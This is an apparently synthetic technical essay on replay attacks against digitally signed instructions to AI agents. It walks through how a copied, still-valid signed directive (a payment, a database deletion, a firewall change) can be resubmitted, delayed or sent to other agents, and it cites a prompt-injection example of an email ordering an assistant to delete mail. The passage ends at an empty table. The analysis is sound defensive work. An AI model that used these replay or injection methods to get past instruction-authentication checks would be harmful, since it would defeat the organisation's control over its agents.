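# Replay attacks on signed instructions to AI agents: why a valid signature does not show that an instruction is fresh

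## Signed instructions to AI agents and how they are replayed

In a replay attack, someone copies a genuine message and sends it again. Because the attacker has not changed the message, it still passes every test of authorship, and the receiving system acts on it again. Cryptographers have studied replay for decades, including in protocols for exchanging keys and moving money. It now concerns AI agents too, because organisations have begun to digitally sign the instructions they give to agents.

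An AI agent is a program that uses a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, to carry out tasks as well as answer questions. It can query a database, change a server's settings or transfer money, often without a person approving the individual steps. The instruction that sets it to work, usually a few lines of ordinary language, is called a *directive*.

Signing is a response to prompt injection. In this attack, someone hides commands in material the agent will read, such as an email or a web page, and the model obeys them as if they came from its user. *Signed-Prompt* (Suo, 2024) gives the example of a user who asks an assistant to summarise an email, and the email tells the assistant to delete all the user's emails.

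Rajagopalan and Rao (2026) explain in *Protecting Context and Prompts* that a language model takes in instructions and data through the same mechanism, so reading the text more carefully does not show whether an instruction is legitimate. The sentence "Verify system integrity by locating authentication credentials" could be a legitimate step in a workflow or an attacker's command, depending on where it came from. Rajagopalan and Rao therefore leave the model as it is and surround it with ordinary, deterministic software that checks the origin of each instruction cryptographically. A program that does this before the agent receives an instruction is called a *verifier*.

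The verifier checks a digital signature. The *signer*, a person or a service, holds a private key, which is a secret number. Signing software combines that key with the exact bytes of the directive to produce a short string called the signature. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature against those bytes, and the check fails if even one character has changed. A certificate ties the public key to a named holder. A certificate authority issues and signs the certificate, and a chain of such certificates leads up to a root certificate that the organisation has decided to trust. The check establishes who signed the directive and that the text is unaltered, and it gives the same result however many times it is run.

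Suo also called the remedy in the 2024 paper "signing", though it involved no keys or cryptographic signature. An encoder, itself a language model working from a prompt, replaced each authorised use of "delete" with a nonsense word, "toeowx". A second model was adjusted to turn "toeowx" into the real deletion command and a plain "delete" into an error. In Suo's tests, on commands in several languages and phrasings, no unsigned request produced the deletion command, but one of the two adjusted models mishandled some authorised requests. As Suo stated, the protection lasts only as long as the word stays secret. The word works like a password, so anyone who sees it once can write new commands with it.

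A cryptographic signature removes that weakness. Someone who intercepts a signed directive can only replay it, because it doesn't help them sign a different one. Several later designs authenticate instructions cryptographically. *A2AS* (2025), a security framework for agents, attaches a hash to each prompt, a short fingerprint computed from the prompt's content, origin and metadata. In *aiAuthZ* (2026), every user message carries a code computed with that user's secret key. Rajagopalan and Rao sign each prompt with the agent's private key.

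### The prompt-signing workflow

Keyfactor's *What is Prompt Signing?* describes a complete procedure for signing directives, which closely follows the way software companies already sign their programs. The account is partly an advertisement, because Keyfactor sells signing and certificate software, including the signing server it recommends.

Keyfactor proposes signing an input only if someone writes it in a step separate from its execution, it has an identifiable authorised issuer, and an unauthorised version could do meaningful harm. Runbooks, system prompts, approvals, lists of permitted tools and hand-offs between agents meet these criteria, but live chat messages, retrieved documents and the results of tool calls do not. The first criterion matters for replay because a directive written in a separate step has to be stored until an agent executes it, usually as a file, and anyone who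 can read the file can copy it.

An authorised person or system submits the text of a directive to a central signing service, which checks that the requester may issue directives of that type. The service then signs the text with a private key that stays inside a hardware security module, a tamper-resistant device for holding keys. The plain-text directive, the signature, and the certificate chain needed to check it are sent together as a *signed directive*.

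Keyfactor supports two standard formats, JSON Web Signature and Cryptographic Message Syntax (CMS). For CMS, it recommends a detached signature, which is stored in a separate file alongside the text. According to Keyfactor's documentation for the signing server, a CMS signature includes the signer's certificate, but a timestamp from an outside time-stamping authority is optional.

At the receiving end, the verifier uses the public key in the certificate to check the signature against the bytes of the directive. It follows the certificate chain up to the organisation's own root. It also checks that the time since signing is within the *freshness window*, the maximum age at which it accepts a directive. If every check succeeds, the verifier passes the text to the agent. Otherwise, it blocks the text and logs the failure.

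The time check is less firmly part of the procedure than the other steps. In Keyfactor's *How to Prevent Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic AI Systems*, the basic workflow ends with the signature check. Freshness is a separate control added afterwards, which the article calls essential for directives that aren't expected to run repeatedly. The article also describes a deployment in containers, isolated program environments that start up, do one job and disappear. The control plane, the software that launches the containers, verifies a directive before placing it in the container's file system. The container verifies the directive again before the agent sees it, but the timestamp check is optional in this second verification.

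### One replay, step by step

Keyfactor's example of a dangerous directive is "transfer 1728 dollars to account 25519". An attack on it could run like this:

1. A finance employee submits the text. The signing service confirms that the employee may order payments, signs the text, and returns the bundle, which the employee's software places in a queue.
2. The verifier takes the bundle from the queue. The signature matches the text and the certificates lead to the company's root. The agent receives the directive and makes the payment.
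3. A contractor with access to the queue's storage copies the bundle.
4. Some time later the contractor puts the copy into the queue. The verifier performs the same computation on the same bytes with the same public key, and gets the same result. A newly started agent, with no record of the earlier payment, pays again.

A freshness window only stops a contractor who replays a signed instruction after the window closes. Tokens in *AIP* (2026), a proposed identity protocol for agents, have the same limit. They expire, so old copies stop working, but a token alone does not prevent replay before then.

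The contractor needed a copy of the bundle and a way to submit it, but not the private key, so storing the key in even the best hardware module would not have prevented the replay. The contractor also did not contact the signing service, so the policy on who may order payments was not checked for the second payment, and the service logged one signing for two payments. Keyfactor suggests that high-risk directives carry two signatures, for example the author's and a security approver's. This makes it harder to get a bad directive signed but does not prevent replay, because the contractor copies both signatures along with the text.

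Syverson's *A Taxonomy of Replay Attacks* described almost the same case in 1994. Ann protects a transfer request with a key that only she knows. Eve could not produce such a request herself, but she copies it on its way to the bank's machine and sends it again. Unlike the contractor, Eve must work out which of the encrypted messages is the transfer. A signed directive travels in plain text, so anyone who opens the file can see its purpose.

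To carry out the attack, an attacker must be able to submit the old instruction by writing to the queue, changing a registry entry, controlling which files a container finds at launch, or starting a job. Keyfactor recommends signing as a defence against attackers with these kinds of access, among others. It correctly argues that an attacker who compromises the orchestration layer, container registry or mounted volume cannot alter a directive without breaking the signature. But the same attacker can replace today's directive with a genuine one from last week, whose signature is still valid because the directive has not been altered.

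Replaying some instructions does little damage. Keyfactor says anyone can harmlessly replay "retrieve the next task from the queue", which is roughly right, since a second run picks up a task that was waiting anyway. A payment instruction is different because its author approved only one transfer, but neither the wording nor the signature limits it to one.

### Where the copies are

Most copies of a signed directive exist because the system needs them. In Keyfactor's reference design, the bundle is stored in a configuration management system, a secret store or an artifact registry (a repository of software and related files), and the agent's container retrieves it at launch. Agents that work in batches add a queue, which holds directives signed in advance. If the control plane mounts the bundle as a volume, which is a directory made visible inside the container, that directory holds another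 copy. Each of these places has its own administrators, backups and access rules, which signing does not change.

Monitoring systems can also hold unintended copies of instructions. Developers record traces, step-by-step accounts of what the software received and did, to find out why an agent misbehaved. *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, part of OpenTelemetry's widely used open standard for such records, defines a field for the instructions given to a model, but a system records this text only if someone has switched the field on. In *Zero-Trust Runtime Verification for Agentic Payment Protocols*, an analysis of agents that make payments, Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026) name traces and debug logs as places from which an attacker could harvest valid authorisations.

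To replay an instruction, an attacker needs both its text and its signature, and a detached signature is in a separate file. Verification is also exact to the byte, as Keyfactor warns when discussing text encodings and line endings, so a logging tool that trims spaces or reformats lines spoils the copy. A record of the whole delivery is dangerous, for instance a debug log of the complete request that brought the bundle to the verifier. An audit log that follows Keyfactor's advice is a more dependable source for the attacker, because it includes the directive and its signature on purpose.

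### Kinds of replay

Replays differ in where the copy goes, where it came from, whether the original arrived, and whether an attacker is involved. Syverson defined replay broadly as capturing a message or part of one to use later, and included cases where the attacker blocks the original. He also distinguished straight replays, which go to the intended recipient, from deflections, which go to someone else. Lan and colleagues at eBay make a similar distinction for payment agents.

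In a *same-context replay*, a still-valid instruction is sent again to the recipient the signer intended. The second payment to account 25519 is an example. Lan and colleagues point out that the source may be an attacker or just a badly configured scheduler that retries too readily.

A *cross-context replay* reuses the directive in a different task or session, or with a different recipient. Suppose an engineer signs "delete all customer records and reload the sample data" for an agent that looks after a test system, but the text does not name the system. Someone submits it to the agent in charge of the live database. That agent trusts the same root certificate, so the signature is valid for it too. The directive can do harm even if it has never run before, and if it has, the live system's verifier has no record of it. Rajagopalan and Rao test their design against a milder version, in which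 an attacker reuses an authenticated prompt from one session in the next.

*Replay from monitoring data* is defined by the source of the copy, which may be sent to the original recipient or to another. Lan and colleagues list it separately because it changes who the attacker might be. People who can read traces and debug logs may have no authority to instruct an agent. If those logs hold complete signed directives and such a person can also reach the agent's input, that person can give the agent orders, but only ones that somebody has given before.

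In *delayed first delivery*, the agent acts on an instruction only once, but at the wrong time. *Attacks on the Constrained Application Protocol (CoAP)* (Preuß Mattsson, Fornehed and colleagues, 2024) describes this attack on a door lock that uses CoAP, a protocol for small connected devices. The attacker sits between the user and the lock. The user sends "unlock", and the attacker holds the message back. The user tries again, the attacker lets the second message through, and the door opens. After the user locks the door and leaves, the attacker delivers the first message, and the door opens again.

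This attack can succeed even when the lock's ordinary replay protection is working. DTLS, a common security protocol for such devices, numbers its packets and rejects any number that has already arrived, but the delayed packet's number has not. Since packets may arrive out of order, the lock accepts late ones within a certain range, by default 64 numbers. Reducing that range to zero defeats this version of the attack, but not a simpler one in which the attacker holds back a single message and delivers it hours later, with no other messages in between. Preuß Mattsson and colleagues conclude that freshness is "completely different from replay protection". In the internet standard *RFC 9175*, Amsüss, Preuß Mattsson and Selander define *freshness* as a measure of when a message was sent, on the recipient's own timescale. They add that the receiving device cannot in general determine this, even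 when a security protocol protects the message.

An attacker can delay a directive in the same way. Suppose an administrator signs an instruction to open a firewall port for an hour of maintenance, sees no response, does the work by hand and closes the port again. If the original directive reaches the agent that evening, the agent opens the port to the attacker. A complete list of accepted directives would not help the verifier catch this, because it has never accepted this one before.

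*Accidental repetition* can happen without an attacker. Kubernetes, a widely used system for running containers, has a unit called a job, a task that runs to completion and stops. Kubernetes' documentation page *Jobs* warns that even a job configured to run one copy, complete once and never restart its container may sometimes start the same program twice. When a run fails, Kubernetes by default retries up to six times before giving up. If the container holds a signed directive to make a payment, the agent could pay and the machine could then crash before the job reports success. Kubernetes would start a replacement on another machine, which would find the same mounted files, verify the same signature and pay again, even though every component had worked as documented.

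Agents also repeat calls on their own. In *Beyond Single-Use Tokens*, Xu, Fan and colleagues (2026) tested agents from three families of language models on 282 high-risk actions, leaving the outcome uncertain in four different ways, for a total of 10,152 runs. The agents frequently issued an equivalent call a second time. From the agent's position, this is reasonable, because if the confirmation of a transfer is lost on the network, the agent cannot tell whether the transfer succeeded. Xu and colleagues count such benign retries as part of the replay problem because the effect on the account is the same. The repeated call may also carry a newly issued token. It is then not strictly a resubmission of an old message, and a check for old tokens will not detect it.

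### How the benefits of signing create the opening

Keyfactor's two articles recommend signing over other ways of authorising directives, and three of the advantages they list also make replay easier.

A verifier can check a signed directive offline, using only the directive, the signature, the certificates and a trusted root. This suits agents on isolated networks, and work already signed can continue during an outage at the signing service. The result depends only on those inputs and, where there is a freshness window, on the clock, so the check does not take into account whether an agent has already carried out the directive. A verifier could keep its own list of past directives without going online, but the list would cover only those that this verifier had accepted. In the container design, the verifier is removed with the container after each task, so the list would have to be stored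 elsewhere.

The same holds for evidence more elaborate than signatures. *Cryptographically verifiable authorization for autonomous AI agents* (2026) proposes zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a request satisfies a rule without revealing the request. Resistance to replay still depends on a record that a gateway keeps outside the proof and updates whenever it accepts a request. The gateway in *aiAuthZ* likewise checks each message against a shared store. These designs give up some of the independence that Keyfactor advertises so that the gateway can check what has already happened.

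Keyfactor also presents it as a strength that many agents can verify the same directive. It describes this verification as idempotent, meaning that doing it twice leaves the same state as doing it once. That is true of checking a signature but not of making a payment or deleting a database, and it is easy to mistakenly apply the description to the action that follows the check. In a system of several agents, a directive may pass through a coordinator and two or three specialists, each of which should be able to confirm where it came from, so the signature must remain valid at every stop. If the signed text doesn't specify which agent should act, every agent that receives a copy has equally good cryptographic grounds for acting. An attacker can then have a directive executed four times by sending one copy to each of four agents, without any agent receiving it twice.

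The remaining advantage is the audit trail. Keyfactor calls every signed directive a "self-contained audit record". An investigator can take it from the archive, check the signature, and establish who ordered what, without relying on the honesty of whoever kept the log. The same property makes the record reusable, since the investigator and the verifier run the same check on the same bytes. Organisations may keep compliance logs for years, and an archived directive will still pass the signature check as long as the verifier accepts the certificates behind it. Encrypting the archive and restricting access to it reduce the risk. A more drastic option is to log only a hash of each bundle, which cannot be replayed. However, an investigator can then verify an order only if the original bundle survives somewhere else, where it would also need protection.

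## What a valid signature proves and what it leaves out

Cryptographers judge a signature scheme by how hard it is to forge a signature. Replaying a signed directive requires no forgery, so even a flawless scheme would not have stopped the contractor who copied the payment directive.

### The definition of a secure signature

*A Digital Signature Scheme Secure Against Adaptive Chosen-Message Attacks* (Goldwasser, Micali and Rivest, 1988) gave the definition of forgery that cryptographers still build on. It describes a signature scheme as having three main algorithms, which generate the keys, sign messages and verify signatures.

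Goldwasser and colleagues ranked attackers by how much help they get from the signer. The weakest has only the public key. The strongest can get any message signed, and can choose each one after seeing the earlier signatures. They called this an *adaptive chosen-message attack* and compared the signer to a notary who must sign more or less arbitrary documents on demand. A central signing service, which signs what authorised staff submit, is in a similar position. They also ranked what an attacker might achieve. The worst outcome for the signer is that the attacker recovers the private key. The mildest is *existential forgery*, where the attacker produces a valid signature on at least one new message, which may be gibberish.

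The standard requirement is that even the strongest attacker cannot achieve even the mildest break. Its full name is *existential unforgeability under chosen-message attack*, and textbooks state it as a game:

1. A referee generates a pair of keys and gives the attacker the public key.
2. The attacker submits messages of its choice, one at a time, and the referee returns a valid signature on each.
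3. The attacker outputs one message and one signature.
4. The attacker wins if the signature is valid for that message and the message is not one of those submitted in step 2.

The scheme is secure if every attacker with a feasible amount of computing time has a negligible chance of winning, meaning a chance that shrinks faster than one over any polynomial in the key length.

The contractor's copy of the payment directive is a pair from step 2. If the contractor outputs it in step 3, verification returns true, but the contractor always loses because the message is already on the list. A scheme can therefore satisfy the definition even if every directive signed with it can be replayed.

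Goldwasser and colleagues deliberately excluded the reuse of a genuine signature from their definition of forgery. To forge a signature, they wrote, is to produce a new one, and passing around an authentic handwritten signature is not forgery. Verification has to accept genuine signatures, so every scheme would fail if returning one counted as forgery.

A stricter version of the game, *strong unforgeability*, also lets the attacker win with a new signature on a message that has already been signed. Some schemes, including the one Goldwasser and colleagues built, allow many valid signatures on the same message. In ECDSA, a widely used scheme based on elliptic curves, anyone can turn a valid signature into a second one with a little arithmetic and no private key, so ECDSA is not strongly unforgeable. But a replayed directive carries its original signature, so the contractor loses the stricter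 game too. Strong unforgeability helps against replay only if the verifier already keeps a list of the signatures it has accepted. It then stops an attacker from getting past the list with a different valid signature on the same message.

Post-quantum algorithms do not prevent replay either. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that forging signatures in their scheme is as hard as factoring large numbers, a problem that a sufficiently large quantum computer could solve. Newer schemes rely on problems that nobody knows how to solve even with such a computer, and Keyfactor advertises support for them in its certificate software. But the contractor did not need to solve any mathematical problem. If anything, the longer a signature resists forgery, the longer an organisation can keep accepting it and any copies of it.

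### What verification cannot depend on

Written as a function, verification is:

Verify(public key, message, signature) → true or false

The verification function has no input for the time, the directives the verifier has already accepted, or the machine that runs the check. In one version of Goldwasser and colleagues' scheme, the signing algorithm takes the number of messages already signed as an input, but the verification algorithm does not. Checking a chain of certificates adds more keys and signatures and requires a clock to check expiry dates, but those dates limit the use of the key, not of any particular directive.

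A function gives the same output whenever it gets the same inputs. So if the answer to a question can differ between two occasions on which the key, message and signature are identical, no verification algorithm can answer it, however strong the cryptography. For directives, there are at least six such questions:

- How long ago did the signer sign it? The same bundle can arrive a minute after signing or a year after.
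- How many times has an agent already carried it out?
- Is it arriving in the right order? Suppose one directive moves money into an account and another pays a supplier from it. Both signatures are valid in either order, but in the wrong order the payment overdraws the account.
- Is this the agent it was meant for? The directive to delete all customer records verifies equally well on the test system and the live one.
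- Are the circumstances those the signer had in mind? An order to switch off a cooling pump may be sensible during maintenance and dangerous at any other time.
- Does the signer still want it? The signer may have found an error in the invoice an hour after authorising the payment.

A signer can include details such as a date or the recipient's name in the message. A valid signature then shows that the signer wrote those details, but other software still has to compare the date with a clock or the name with the machine's identity. The signer can't include how many times the instruction will have been executed or whether they will still want it carried out, because both can change after signing.

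This also limits what Keyfactor calls non-repudiable authenticity, the property that a signer cannot deny having issued a directive. If the company's bank statement shows two payments of 1728 dollars, the signature is evidence that the employee ordered at least one of them, but it may not show whether the employee ordered both. In a deterministic scheme such as Ed25519, signing the same text twice with the same key produces the same signature, so a genuine second order and a replay can be identical.

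Keyfactor presents prompt signing as having the same security model as code signing, and says the only meaningful difference is that a language model may respond differently to the same text. For replay, a bigger difference is that an agent should carry out some signed instructions, such as payment orders, only once. Publishers expect users to run a signed program as often as they like, so code signing never had to limit the number of runs. Its closest equivalent to replay is a downgrade attack, in which someone installs an old, validly signed version with a known flaw.

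Two of the further layers of defence that Keyfactor recommends can also miss a replayed instruction. One checks whether the signer has authority to issue directives of this type. In the other, a second AI system, called a "guardian agent", examines the text for danger. The copy has the same signer and text as the original, which passed both checks. Keyfactor also proposes human approval for high-consequence actions, and a reviewer might remember the first payment and notice the repeat.

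### Revoking a certificate and withdrawing a directive

Keyfactor tells verifiers to check whether the certificate authority has revoked the signer's certificate, which can happen after signing. An authority might revoke a certificate because someone has stolen the private key. To check, the verifier either downloads a *certificate revocation list* or queries an online service.

Revoking a key can invalidate everything signed with it. Suppose a signing service has used one key to sign 200 queued directives, and an author wants to cancel one. Revoking the key's certificate would also block the other 199, which the service would have to sign again with a new key. If the certificate is not revoked, the unwanted directive remains in force. Revocation lists identify certificates by serial number and have no entries for individual directives, so to withdraw a single directive, an organisation needs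 a separate list that every verifier checks.

Even revoking a certificate may not stop an old instruction. Many systems still accept a signature if a trusted timestamp shows that it predates the revocation, so that documents signed in good faith remain valid. For agents without network access, Keyfactor suggests bundling revocation information with their software, but these agents will not learn of later revocations. Revocation lists are also signed documents, so an attacker can replay an old list that does not yet include the certificate. For this reason, a list normally includes the date the next one is due, and a careful verifier rejects an overdue list.

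### From "once said" to "still believes"

Designers of key-exchange protocols faced the problem of old but genuine messages decades ago. In 1978 Roger Needham and Michael Schroeder published a protocol that lets two parties, Alice and Bob, obtain a shared key from a trusted server. The server sends Alice a new session key and a package that only Bob can open, which contains the same key and Alice's name. Alice forwards the package to Bob. He encrypts a random number with the session key and sends it to her. She shows that she holds the key by subtracting one from the number and sending back the result, encrypted with the same key.

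Dorothy Denning and Giovanni Sacco described an attack on this protocol in 1981. An eavesdropper records the package from an old session, later obtains that session's key, and sends Bob the old package. Bob opens it, sees that it came from the server, and replies with a random number encrypted under the old key. The eavesdropper can decrypt the number and answer correctly, so Bob concludes that he is talking to Alice. The correct answer shows that the other party currently holds the key, but not that the server issued it recently. Denning and Sacco proposed adding timestamps to the server's messages.

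Needham later helped to express the missing step as a formal rule. The logic that Burrows, Abadi and Needham, in *A Logic of Authentication*, published in 1990 distinguishes between "Q said X", which means that Q sent X at some time, and "Q believes X", which means that Q stands by X in the present run of the protocol. Three of its rules, in simplified form, show how a recipient P gets from a signature to a conclusion:

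1. If P believes that a public key belongs to Q, and sees X signed with the matching private key, then P may conclude that Q once said X.
2. If P believes that Q once said X, and that X is fresh, then P may conclude that Q believes X. Here "fresh" means that nobody sent X in a message before the current run. This is the *nonce-verification rule*.
3. If P believes that Q believes X, and that Q has authority over X, then P may conclude X.

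The logic can treat the payment directive as the statement "this payment should be made". The valid signature lets the verifier apply the first rule and conclude that the employee once ordered this payment. The company's policy on who may order payments supplies the authority that the third rule requires. But the second rule requires evidence of freshness. Without it, the verifier cannot conclude that the payment should be made, and a system that passes the directive to the agent anyway has skipped the second rule.

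Under another rule, a whole message is fresh if any part of it is. One fresh value inside the signed bytes is therefore enough to show that the instruction is fresh, provided the recipient has grounds to believe that the value is fresh. However, the logic divides time only into the past and the present run, and assumes that whatever a party believes in the present holds until the run ends. It therefore does not cover a signer who cancels an order while the agent is preparing to execute it.

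Burrows and colleagues also found a replay attack on signed messages, in a draft of X.509, the standard that defines the usual format for certificates. In the draft's three-message protocol, Alice first sends Bob a signed message containing a timestamp, a random number, Bob's name and her data. The draft suggested that Bob need not check the timestamp, apparently because the third message was supposed to show that the first was recent. Without that check, Bob can conclude only that Alice once said the data. The attack runs as follows:

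1. An intruder sends Bob an old signed message from Alice. Bob does not check the timestamp, and replies with a new random number.
2. The intruder gets Alice to start a separate conversation with the intruder, and gives her Bob's number as the intruder's own.
3. Alice signs the number and returns it, as the protocol requires.
4. The intruder forwards her signature to Bob, who takes it as proof that the old message is new.

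Bob has accepted an old message even though he received two genuine signatures from Alice, one of them on a number he had just chosen. Burrows and colleagues suggested adding Bob's name to the third message so that he would reject a signature Alice made for the intruder. A simpler version of the same risk arises when a container skips the timestamp check because the control plane has already done it. An attacker who can swap the mounted file after the control plane verifies it, but before the container does, can substitute an old directive.

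### One signature, two executions

Gavin Lowe's hierarchy of authentication properties, published in 1997, can be used to identify exactly which guarantee a replay breaks. *Property Specification*, part of the manual for the security protocol checker Tamarin Prover, expresses these properties as formulas about two kinds of event, *Running* and *Commit*. For a signed instruction, *Running* can represent the signer signing it, and *Commit* can represent the verifier accepting it.

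*Non-injective agreement* holds if, for every Commit, the named signer was previously Running with that recipient and the same message. *Injective agreement* also requires each Commit to have its own Running. For injective agreement, *Casper* (Lowe, Broadfoot and colleagues, 2009), the manual for another protocol checker, adds the condition that each run of the recipient "corresponds to a unique run" of the sender.

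Suppose the finance employee signs the payment directive, D, for a particular verifier on Monday morning, and the contractor replays it on Thursday:

- Monday, 9:00: Running(employee, verifier, D)
- Monday, 9:05: Commit(verifier, employee, D)
- Thursday, 14:00: Commit(verifier, employee, D)

Non-injective agreement holds because the signing at 9:00 on Monday comes before both acceptances and can account for each. Injective agreement fails because there are two acceptances and only one signing. Tamarin's formula allows only one Commit for each message, so it is false for both Monday's and Thursday's acceptances. This is reasonable because the formula has no information about which acceptance was genuine. If the contractor's copy had reached the verifier first, the employee's submission would have been the repeat.

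The formula would also be false if the employee signed D twice to pay two invoices for the same amount. To tell such orders apart, the message needs a value that is new each time, as Tamarin Prover's manual points out. The recipient must also check that the value has not been used before. In one of the manual's examples, Alice signs her name and a fresh random number and sends them to Bob. The manual states the authentication property that if Bob believes Alice sent a message, she did send it. But Bob's rule keeps no record of earlier numbers, so he can accept the same signed message any number of times.

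Lowe's agreement properties also require the signer to have intended the message for this particular recipient, which is often not the case when many agents can verify a directive. *Extending the Authentication Hierarchy with One-Way Agreement*, by Wilson, Asplund and Johansson, adds versions without that requirement. The table applies the extended hierarchy to a system that checks signatures but keeps no record of the instructions it has accepted.

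| Property | What must be true whenever a verifier accepts a directive | Directive names no recipient | Directive names its recipient, and the verifier checks the name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aliveness | The signer has taken part in the protocol at some time | Guaranteed | Guaranteed |
| Weak agreement | The signer has signed something for this verifier | Not guaranteed | Guaranteed |
| One-way non-injective agreement | The signer has signed this exact text | Guaranteed | Guaranteed |
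| Non-injective agreement | The signer has signed this exact text for this verifier | Not guaranteed | Guaranteed |
| One-way injective agreement | The signer has signed this exact text, and there has been no other acceptance of it | Not guaranteed | Not guaranteed |
| Injective agreement | The signer has signed this exact text for this verifier, and there has been no other acceptance of it | Not guaranteed | Not guaranteed |

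The one-way injective property covers acceptances by any verifier, so an attacker who sends one copy of a signed instruction to each of four agents violates it.

A security proof may establish only one of the weaker properties. Wilson and colleagues cite a formal analysis of a draft of TLS 1.3, the protocol that protects most web traffic. The authentication property in that analysis corresponds to one-way non-injective agreement, so proving it did not rule out replay. They stress that this does not mean replay attacks on TLS are possible. Likewise, a proof of "authentication" for a signing product gives little assurance against replay unless the property is injective.

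A one-way message is particularly hard to protect against replay. *Injective Synchronisation* (Cremers, Mauw and de Vink, 2006) gives the example of a car key that sends an encrypted unlock signal. An intruder cannot construct the signal but can record it and then open the car at will. The paper also gives a structural test, called the loop property, for protocols that resist this attack. Roughly, before accepting, the recipient must send something that influences the other party's reply. The test is sufficient but not necessary. A directive signed in advance fails it because the verifier sends nothing to the signer.

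*Verifying cryptographic protocols, I* (Paulson, 2022) describes a car lock that rejects replayed signals. The car encrypts a new random number with a key it shares with the fob, and the fob decrypts the number and sends it back. A recording of an earlier reply fails because the number has changed. A verifier could do the same by sending the signer a new random number to include in each directive. The signer would then have to be available whenever an agent was about to start work, so organisations could no longer sign directives ahead of time and check them offline. A verifier that cannot contact the signer has to rely on a clock or on its own record of the directives it has already accepted.

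## Why one-time operations are most exposed: the case of configuration changes

The harm from a replayed instruction depends on what happens when the agent carries it out again. Reporting the free disk space twice wastes a little computing time, but making a payment twice loses the organisation the full amount again. Configuration changes are harder to judge, because an immediate repeat often has no effect, while one a few days later can undo other people's work.

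### What a second execution does

The table sorts directives by the effect of repeating them, assuming that the agent carries out each one as its author meant.

| Operation | Example | Repeated at once | Repeated after other changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | "Send the supplier our current stock levels" | The supplier gets the same figures again | The supplier gets newer figures, perhaps after the contract has ended |
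| Setting a value | "Set the session timeout to 15 minutes" | No change | Overwrites any later setting |
| Adding | "Add two servers" | Two more servers | Two more servers |
| Toggling | "Switch maintenance mode" | Reverses the first execution | Turns the mode on or off, depending on its current state |
| Creating | "Create an account called audit1" | An error or a duplicate | Recreates the account if someone has removed it |
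| Deleting | "Delete the database called staging" | Nothing left to delete | Deletes any newer database with that name |
| Transferring | "Transfer 1728 dollars to account 25519" | A second payment | A second payment |

Certificate enrollment is a form of creating, since each execution can produce a new credential.

Keyfactor contrasts the transfer with "retrieve the next task from the queue", which it describes as idempotent and independent of context. "Idempotent" is the wrong word if fetching a task also removes it. If the queue holds tasks A, B and C, one fetch leaves B and C, and two leave only C. A repeat is usually harmless only because B was waiting anyway. It can still do damage if B must wait for A to finish, or if the agent acting on the repeat removes B and then crashes. The payment directive does not depend on a queue, because it contains everything an agent needs to move the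 money.

The wording of a directive does not always show which row it belongs in. Repeating "Add this address to the list of allowed senders" has no effect if the software ignores duplicates, but if the list is a plain text file, each execution adds another line. In an internet standard on web requests that an attacker may be able to replay, Thomson notes that whether a replay is tolerable depends on the resource the request acts on, so only the server that holds the resource can determine this. A signing service is poorly placed to do so because it has access to the directive's text but not to the system the agent will change.

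Agents add further uncertainty because a language model may choose different steps the second time. Keyfactor's examples of directives that nobody expects to repeat include implementing a specific item from a backlog, a development team's list of pending work. An agent that receives the item again might find the feature finished and stop, or it might build a second version or overwrite corrections that colleagues have made since.

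Some tool developers already label whether a call is safe to repeat. The Model Context Protocol (2026), an open standard for connecting agents to tools, defines four optional labels, including one for tools that only read and one for tools that an agent can safely call again with the same arguments. A tool with no labels is treated as potentially destructive and unsafe to repeat. A similar default would be sensible for directives. A verifier could allow each directive to be executed only once unless the signer has marked it as repeatable inside the signed text. The protocol's own labels cannot be used for this because they describe single tools, while one directive may trigger calls to several. The maintainers also stress that the labels are only hints, which a dishonest server can set falsely.

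Keyfactor also cites one-time work as a reason to prefer signatures to whitelists, which are lists of approved prompts. It argues that maintaining a whitelist entry for a prompt that will run only once takes more effort than it is worth. But an administrator can delete a whitelist entry after the prompt has run, while copies of a signed directive keep their signatures. The directives for which signing saves the most administrative work therefore also most need protection against replay.

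### Idempotence and its limit

Let *x* be the state of a system before an agent carries out a directive, and let *f* be the change the directive makes, so that *f(x)* is the state afterwards. The operation is *idempotent* if, for every state *x*:

f(f(x)) = f(x)

Setting a timeout to 15 minutes meets this definition, because the timeout ends up at 15 minutes whether the instruction is executed once or twice. Adding two servers does not, because if *x* is the number of servers, then f(x) = x + 2 but f(f(x)) = x + 4. A toggle also fails, because the second execution cancels the first, so f(f(x)) = x.

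Web developers rely on this property when a connection fails and they cannot tell whether a request arrived. *The Idempotency-Key HTTP Header Field* (Jena and Dalal, 2024) lists the standard web request types that have it, including PUT, which stores a value, and DELETE. MDN, a reference site for web developers, says "no harm is done" if a server receives several identical requests, as long as the method is idempotent. The Model Context Protocol maintainers likewise say their label means, in practice, "safe to retry on failure".

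That advice is reasonable for a retry that follows within seconds. An attacker can wait. Suppose that after the directive has run, somebody makes another change, *g*. The system is now in the state g(f(x)), and a replay puts it in this state:

f(g(f(x)))

The replay is harmless only if *f*(*g*(*f*(*x*))) equals *g*(*f*(*x*)). Idempotence does not guarantee that, because it covers two executions of *f* in a row, and here *g* runs between them.

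If *f* and *g* affect separate things, such as a timeout and a printer, their order makes no difference, so f(g(f(x))) = g(f(f(x))). Since *f* is idempotent, this equals g(f(x)), and replaying *f* changes nothing. If *g* changed the same setting as *f*, the replay overwrites *g*'s change. The signer cannot know when signing which kind of change will follow. As changes accumulate, replaying an old directive becomes more likely to undo one of them, so copies tend to become more dangerous with age.

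Fielding et al. warned in *Hypertext Transfer Protocol*, the 1999 version of the web's main protocol, that a sequence of requests may not be idempotent even if every request in it is. They count a sequence as idempotent only if repeating all or any part of it leaves the result unchanged. Opening a port and then closing it fails this test because, although repeating both steps leaves the port closed, repeating only the opening leaves it open. An attacker can choose which part to repeat.

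TLS 1.3 has a feature called 0-RTT that lets a returning visitor's browser send data in its first message, before the server has replied. This saves time but allows an attacker to replay the data. *Replay Attacks on 0-RTT*, an appendix to the 2018 standard for TLS 1.3, treats idempotence as the minimum an application needs to use the feature safely, and warns that an attacker can store a message and move "a delete to after a create". For example, an agent might delete an old staging database on Monday and build a new one under the same name on Tuesday. If an attacker replays Monday's instruction on Wednesday, the agent deletes the new database.

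MacCárthaigh (2017), in *Security review of TLS1.3 0-RTT*, came to the same conclusion about idempotence for a different reason. An idempotent application can still have side effects that an attacker can measure, such as a change in response time, and MacCárthaigh considered it impractical to remove them all. These side effects matter most when they reveal the content of an encrypted message. Signed directives usually travel in plain text, so reordering is the more serious problem for them.

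### A port that reopens three days later

A network administrator needs to let an outside contractor repair a database, so the firewall must accept connections from the internet for one morning. The administrator's directive is "Open port 5432 on the database firewall". Events then unfold as follows:

| Time | Event | Port 5432 |
|---|---|---|
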